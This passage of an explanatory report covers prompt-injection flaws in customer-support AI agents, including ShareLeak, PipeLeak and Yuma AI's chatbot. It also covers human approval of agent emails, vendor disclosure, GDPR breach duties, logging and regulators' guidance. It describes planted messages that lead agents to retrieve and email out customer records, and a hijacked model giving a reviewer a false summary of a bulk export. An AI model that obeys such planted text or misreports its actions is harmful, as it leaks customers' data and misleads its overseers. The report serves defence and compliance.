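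Capsule disagreed. Its chief executive, Naor Paz, told VentureBeat that "if the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent." Capsule also thought the defaults were insecure, because a system built for automation shouldn't let text from a public form change the agent's goal.

Salesforce's own descriptions of its products give Paz some support. IT Brew (2025) found that the company defined agentic AI as technology that lets agents "act autonomously without human oversight". On another page, Salesforce argues for keeping humans in control of AI but admits it is sometimes "just not realistic" for people to review everything an AI produces.

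After VentureBeat's article appeared, Salesforce switched on approval by default for emails sent by agents, according to a company statement relayed by Claw Times. This largely met Capsule's complaint about defaults. It also avoided the extreme that Paz had objected to, because the agent could still look up records and draft messages without approval. But the change covered only email, so it wouldn't have stopped SalesBleed, which Zenity reported two months later and which didn't send an email.

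#### How carefully people review

Approval is only useful if the reviewer reads the message. Nobody seems to have published data on how often support staff catch a bad email that an agent has asked them to approve. The nearest evidence comes from Salesforce, which requires users to confirm emails written by its AI tools and gives the "send" button the same colour and font as "edit" to reduce the risk that they send a message before reading it. The company evidently expects some people to approve emails without looking.

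Even a careless reviewer can limit bulk theft. Suppose a planted message makes the agent send out 40 records per email, and the reviewer catches one bad email in 20. If the shop stops the agent at the first catch, an average of 19 emails get through, carrying 760 records. That is a serious leak, but less than half a per cent of the customer list. The same reviewer is nearly useless against a thief who wants a single address, because the one email needed gets through 95% of the time.

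The calculation assumes the reviewer judges each email independently. A tired employee who has approved 19 similar messages may be more likely to approve the twentieth, which would increase the loss.

If the shop's agent sends 10,000 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to read, reviewing them all would take 83 hours of staff time a day. Reviewers would probably get tired, and since nearly all the emails would be harmless, they would get used to approving them. The shop can instead let code send any email that goes to the address on file and contains only that customer's data, and have staff review the rest. If 1% of emails fail this test, one person can review those 100 in 50 minutes.

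The reviewer also needs reliable information. A model under an attacker's control could describe a bulk export as a routine delivery update, so the approval screen shouldn't rely on the model's summary. Ordinary code can take the recipient, the number of customers and the types of data directly from the pending tool call. An employee can then quickly spot a problem, such as an email that would send 40 customers' addresses to an unknown domain.

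## Who answers for the records an agent discloses?

If the shop's agent emails 40 customers' addresses to a stranger, three companies may have contributed to the leak. The shop chose what the agent could read, a platform such as Copilot Studio or Agentforce supplied the tools and their default settings, and another company trained the model that followed the stranger's instructions. Under European law, the shop has primary responsibility, although the platform may share the liability. The model's maker often has the smallest legal role.

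### How vendors handled reported flaws

Microsoft gave ShareLeak a CVE number, treating it as a flaw in its own product. Salesforce called the route by which PipeLeak sent data out "configuration-specific", which put part of the blame on its customers. CSO Online noted that PipeLeak reportedly did not qualify for a CVE number, even though it was the flaw labelled "critical". Tenable's advisory on Yuma AI's chatbot listed no known solution.

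| Flaw | Vendor's response | What companies using the product could do |
|---|---|---|
| ShareLeak | A patch, then a CVE number a week later | Search their logs for leaks before the patch |
| PipeLeak | No CVE number when Capsule published it; afterwards a fix, and approval of emails by default | Turn on approval, and check for leaks if they happened to read about the flaw |
| Yuma AI's chatbot | Apparently none in public | Switch off the chat or its access to orders |

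CVE numbers traditionally help customers work out which software to update, but cloud vendors usually fix flaws on their own servers, so customers have nothing to install. Salesforce's disclosure policy promises advance warning to customers who must act to fix a flaw. But a company also needs to know about flaws the vendor has already fixed, because someone may have taken its records before the fix, and the law may require the company to report the theft. Microsoft's approach was more useful in this respect, whoever was at fault.

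Salesforce does have a point about configuration, because a vendor can't know which records a company's agent needs or whom it should email. The company makes those choices. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), takes a similar view in a January 2026 report. It says organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate, and its examples of poor practice include connecting an agent to databases its tasks don't require.

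The argument for blaming platforms is that they set the defaults, which many small shops will never change. A careful company can still misjudge a tool, as Tenable's researchers did when "get item" returned three reservations instead of one. A shop that uses Yuma AI's chat has even less control, because it can't add an owner check to Yuma's software.

Salesforce had partly accepted responsibility for defaults before Capsule published PipeLeak. Its *Security Advisories* lists ten standard actions, including resetting a password and cancelling an order, that began requiring confirmation in August 2025 because of prompt injection. Salesforce left custom actions to its customers and recommended that they require confirmation for sensitive ones. If the agent asks the person in the chat to confirm, this can stop a planted message from resetting someone's password, but it won't stop an attacker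 in the chat, who can confirm the action themselves.

It seems fairest to assign each fault to the company that could have prevented it. Yuma AI could have checked who owned an order, and Microsoft could have kept form comments out of the agent's instructions. If a company lets a lead-sorting agent search every contact and email anyone, that mistake is the company's own, though Salesforce made it easier by leaving approval off.

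### Duties under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes between controllers and processors, as does the very similar law the UK kept after leaving the EU. A controller decides why and how to use people's data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller of its customers' records, whether an employee or an agent reads them.

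*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), applies these roles to agents. A supplier that provides the whole agent to the shop as a service is a processor, as is an outside company whose language model receives customers' data. If the shop runs everything on its own computers, the model's maker receives no data and normally has no role in the processing. A supplier that uses the shop's chats to train models for its own purposes generally becomes a controller for that training.

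According to the guide, the controller should document where the data goes and what role each company has, including the processor's suppliers. This can be difficult, and the ICO lists that difficulty among the new risks that agents bring.

| Duty | Who has it | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Security appropriate to the risk (Article 32) | Controller and processor | An owner check on every lookup |
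| Data protection by design and by default (Article 25) | Controller | A delivery tool that returns only the status and date |
| Choosing processors that offer sufficient guarantees (Article 28) | Controller | Asking a chatbot supplier how it verifies customers |
| Reporting a breach to the regulator (Article 33) | Controller | A report within 72 hours |
| Telling the controller about a breach (Article 33) | Processor | A prompt warning from the platform |

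The AEPD illustrates data protection by design with a guest list. A company that wants to know whether an employee is on the list could download the whole list or ask the organiser about that one person. Asking the organiser collects less data, whether a person or an agent does it.

Article 25 applies only to controllers. The GDPR encourages software makers to design their products with data protection in mind but doesn't require it. So if a platform comes with an unsafe default, the shop has to find and change it or choose another product. This doesn't suit the way small shops buy software, which is a good reason for regulators to press platforms about their defaults.

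A leak doesn't necessarily mean the shop broke the law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency (*VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite*). It held that a breach doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. A shop whose only protection was an instruction to the model would probably struggle to prove this, because published tests show that models sometimes break such instructions.

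Customers can also claim compensation. If the shop and the platform are both responsible for the same harm, a customer can claim the full amount from either, and whichever pays can recover the other's share. Suppose a court awards 40 customers €500 each and finds the platform 60% responsible. The shop could pay the whole €20,000 and then recover €12,000 from the platform. But the platform, as a processor, is liable only if it broke the GDPR's rules for processors or ignored the lawful instructions of the shop, which is the controller. If it did neither, the shop may have to pay the full amount itself.

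### Reporting a breach within 72 hours

A controller has to report a breach to its regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. EU regulators consider a controller aware once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. If one of the shop's employees notices strange outgoing emails at nine on Monday morning and confirms at noon that they contain customers' addresses, the shop has until noon on Thursday to report the breach.

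If the platform discovers the leak, it has to tell the shop without undue delay, but the GDPR sets no number of hours. The shop's 72 hours generally start when the platform tells it, so if the platform is slow, customers could go weeks without knowing about the leak even if the shop meets its deadline. The shop can set a specific limit in the contract, such as 24 hours.

A public notice about a flaw matters even after the vendor has fixed it, because it gives the company a reason to investigate whether anyone exploited the flaw. Learning of a flaw doesn't alone start the deadline for reporting a breach, because there may not have been one.

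The report should give the approximate number of people and records affected, where possible. The shop can send details in stages if it doesn't have them all within 72 hours. If the breach is likely to put people at high risk, for example because a customer is hiding from a former partner, the shop generally has to tell them too.

### Logs of tool outputs

To report accurately, the shop has to know whose records left, and ordinary logs may not show that.

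| What the shop logged | What it can find out afterwards |
|---|---|
| Chat replies only | What the agent wrote in the chat, but not what it emailed |
| Tool calls only | Which orders the agent requested by number, but not whose records a search returned |
| Tool outputs | Whose records reached the model |
| Tool outputs and everything sent out | Whose records may have left, and usually where they went |

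Suppose a planted message made the agent run 50 searches, each returning up to 40 records. The shop might find from logged tool outputs that the searches retrieved 1,100 different customers' records. If it had logged only the tool calls, it would know that at most 2,000 customers were affected but not which ones, and might have to warn all 200,000. Rerunning the searches wouldn't reliably identify them, because orders and addresses change.

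The tool outputs give an upper limit on the records disclosed, since the agent may not have sent out everything it read. The outgoing messages can narrow this down, unless the attacker had the agent encode the data.

The AEPD recommends logging the information an agent processes, the sources it reads and the services it uses, including inputs and outputs. It warns that these logs hold data about the agent's users and the people in the records, perhaps including some whose data the company should never have processed. Outside suppliers may keep their own logs.

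Full logs are therefore another database that an attacker could steal. If each of the shop's 50,000 daily sessions adds one order record to the log, 90 days of logs hold 4.5 million copies of customers' records. An attacker who reached the logs would not need the agent, as the exposed chat transcripts at Sears Home Services showed.

The shop can reduce this risk by logging the customer number, the order number and the names of the fields, without their values. A log entry would show that the agent read the delivery address on order 48212, but not the address itself. This is enough to identify the people affected, except in free text, such as a support ticket that mentions a neighbour, so the shop may need to keep encrypted copies of those outputs for a shorter time.

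Deleting logs too early, however, can leave a company unable to check for past leaks. Capsule published ShareLeak in April 2026, but the period that companies needed to check began on 24 November 2025. A company that first heard of the flaw in April and kept its logs for 90 days would already have deleted those from the start of that period. Keeping the smaller entries for a year and the full outputs for a few weeks seems a reasonable compromise, though investigators would lose some detail about older leaks.

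Customers also have rights over their data in the logs. If a customer asks for a copy of what the shop holds about her, the shop has to find her entries and avoid disclosing anyone else's. This is much easier if each entry includes a customer number.

### The United States

The US has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission can treat poor security as an unfair or deceptive business practice, and separate laws cover sectors such as health care and banking. Every state also has a breach notification law. These laws generally require the company that owns the data to notify the people affected, and a supplier that holds the data to notify the owner. Meta, for example, reported the Instagram takeovers to state authorities in Maine and Nebraska.

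The deadlines and definitions vary by state. Many of the laws apply only when a person's name leaks along with certain details, such as a Social Security number or the means to access a bank account. If the shop's agent leaked names, home addresses and purchases, the shop might have to report the breach in Europe but not in many US states.

### Regulators' guidance on agents

The Spanish guide gives the most direct advice on support agents. It adapts a security principle called the Rule of 2, which resembles Willison's lethal trifecta. Under this rule, an agent should not combine uncontrolled input, access to sensitive information and automatic action without human supervision. In the AEPD's example, an agent that answers email accepts messages that may contain attacks, can read sensitive data without restriction and can send replies by itself. The guide says nobody should allow that configuration.

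Zenity's replica of McKinsey's customer-service agent had all three features. The rule, read strictly, would also forbid the shop's public chat, because each reply is an automatic action. The shop could argue that an owner check restricts the agent's access enough, since the example describes unrestricted access. The guide leaves some room for that argument because it calls the rule a starting point for risk analysis.

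The AEPD also recommends automatic circuit breakers that stop an agent when mass access to data is detected, much like a scanner that blocks bulk enumeration. It lists shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as a threat. This weakens the argument that a vendor has done its part by offering an approval step that is off by default.

The ICO's position is less settled. In a report quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the regulator said that an AI system's agency does not remove "human, and therefore organisational, responsibility". But Inside Privacy notes that the report isn't intended as guidance. In October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on how organisations manage the risks of agents, according to SC Media UK's *UK privacy watchdog secures AI company commitments on data protection*.

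Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) issued guidelines on generative AI in July 2026. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *PDPC issues Advisory Guidelines on Use of Personal Data in Generative AI*, the guidelines set out separate responsibilities for the companies involved. Model providers must comply with the country's data protection law when they process personal data to develop and deploy their models.

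Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) oversees many large technology companies for the EU. *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the regulator expected more cases involving agents. So far it has concentrated on a problem other than agents disclosing records. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, deals mainly with companies that had planned to train models on private messages collected through agents. Several have now committed not to do so.

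### Enforcement so far

No regulator seems to have published a penalty against a company whose support agent disclosed customers' records. The closest ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case involved no leaked data and doesn't bind courts elsewhere, but a company that blamed its agent for a leak would probably also have that defense rejected.

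In September 2026, Spain received its first report of a breach carried out with an AI agent. The agent was the attacker's tool, and it found a flaw that let it change personal data and read invoices. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports the view of the AEPD, Spain's data protection agency, that an attacker's use of a model doesn't mean its provider built it for malicious purposes. The agency also advised organisations to review their response times, because procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow.

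#### Bee Cheng Hiang

Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach is a useful analogy, although it didn't involve a support agent. On 25 April 2026, the food retailer Bee Cheng Hiang sent marketing emails that exposed more than 95,000 email addresses. An employee had asked an AI tool to write the program that sent the emails in batches, but hadn't specified that recipients' addresses should be hidden from one another.

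Chee reports that the PDPC attributed the breach to human error and found no malfunction in the AI tool. The company had relied on one employee, with no supervisory review and no policy on using AI at work. The employee had tested the program by checking its activity logs, which showed that it ran but not what customers would see, and had not opened the test email. A shop that logs its agent's tool calls but not the outputs could miss a leak in the same way.

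Bee Cheng Hiang reported the breach within two days and told its customers. The PDPC accepted a voluntary undertaking to improve instead of imposing a fine, which could have reached S$1 million or 10% of the company's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever was higher. The decision suggests that a regulator will look at a company's testing and supervision before it blames the AI tool, but it leaves open how a regulator would divide fault between a company and a platform whose own software disclosed the records.

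The company now requires at least two employees to check every bulk email. It also agreed to install software that blocks mass emails with several addresses in a single field, so preventing another leak won't depend entirely on employees noticing the mistake.
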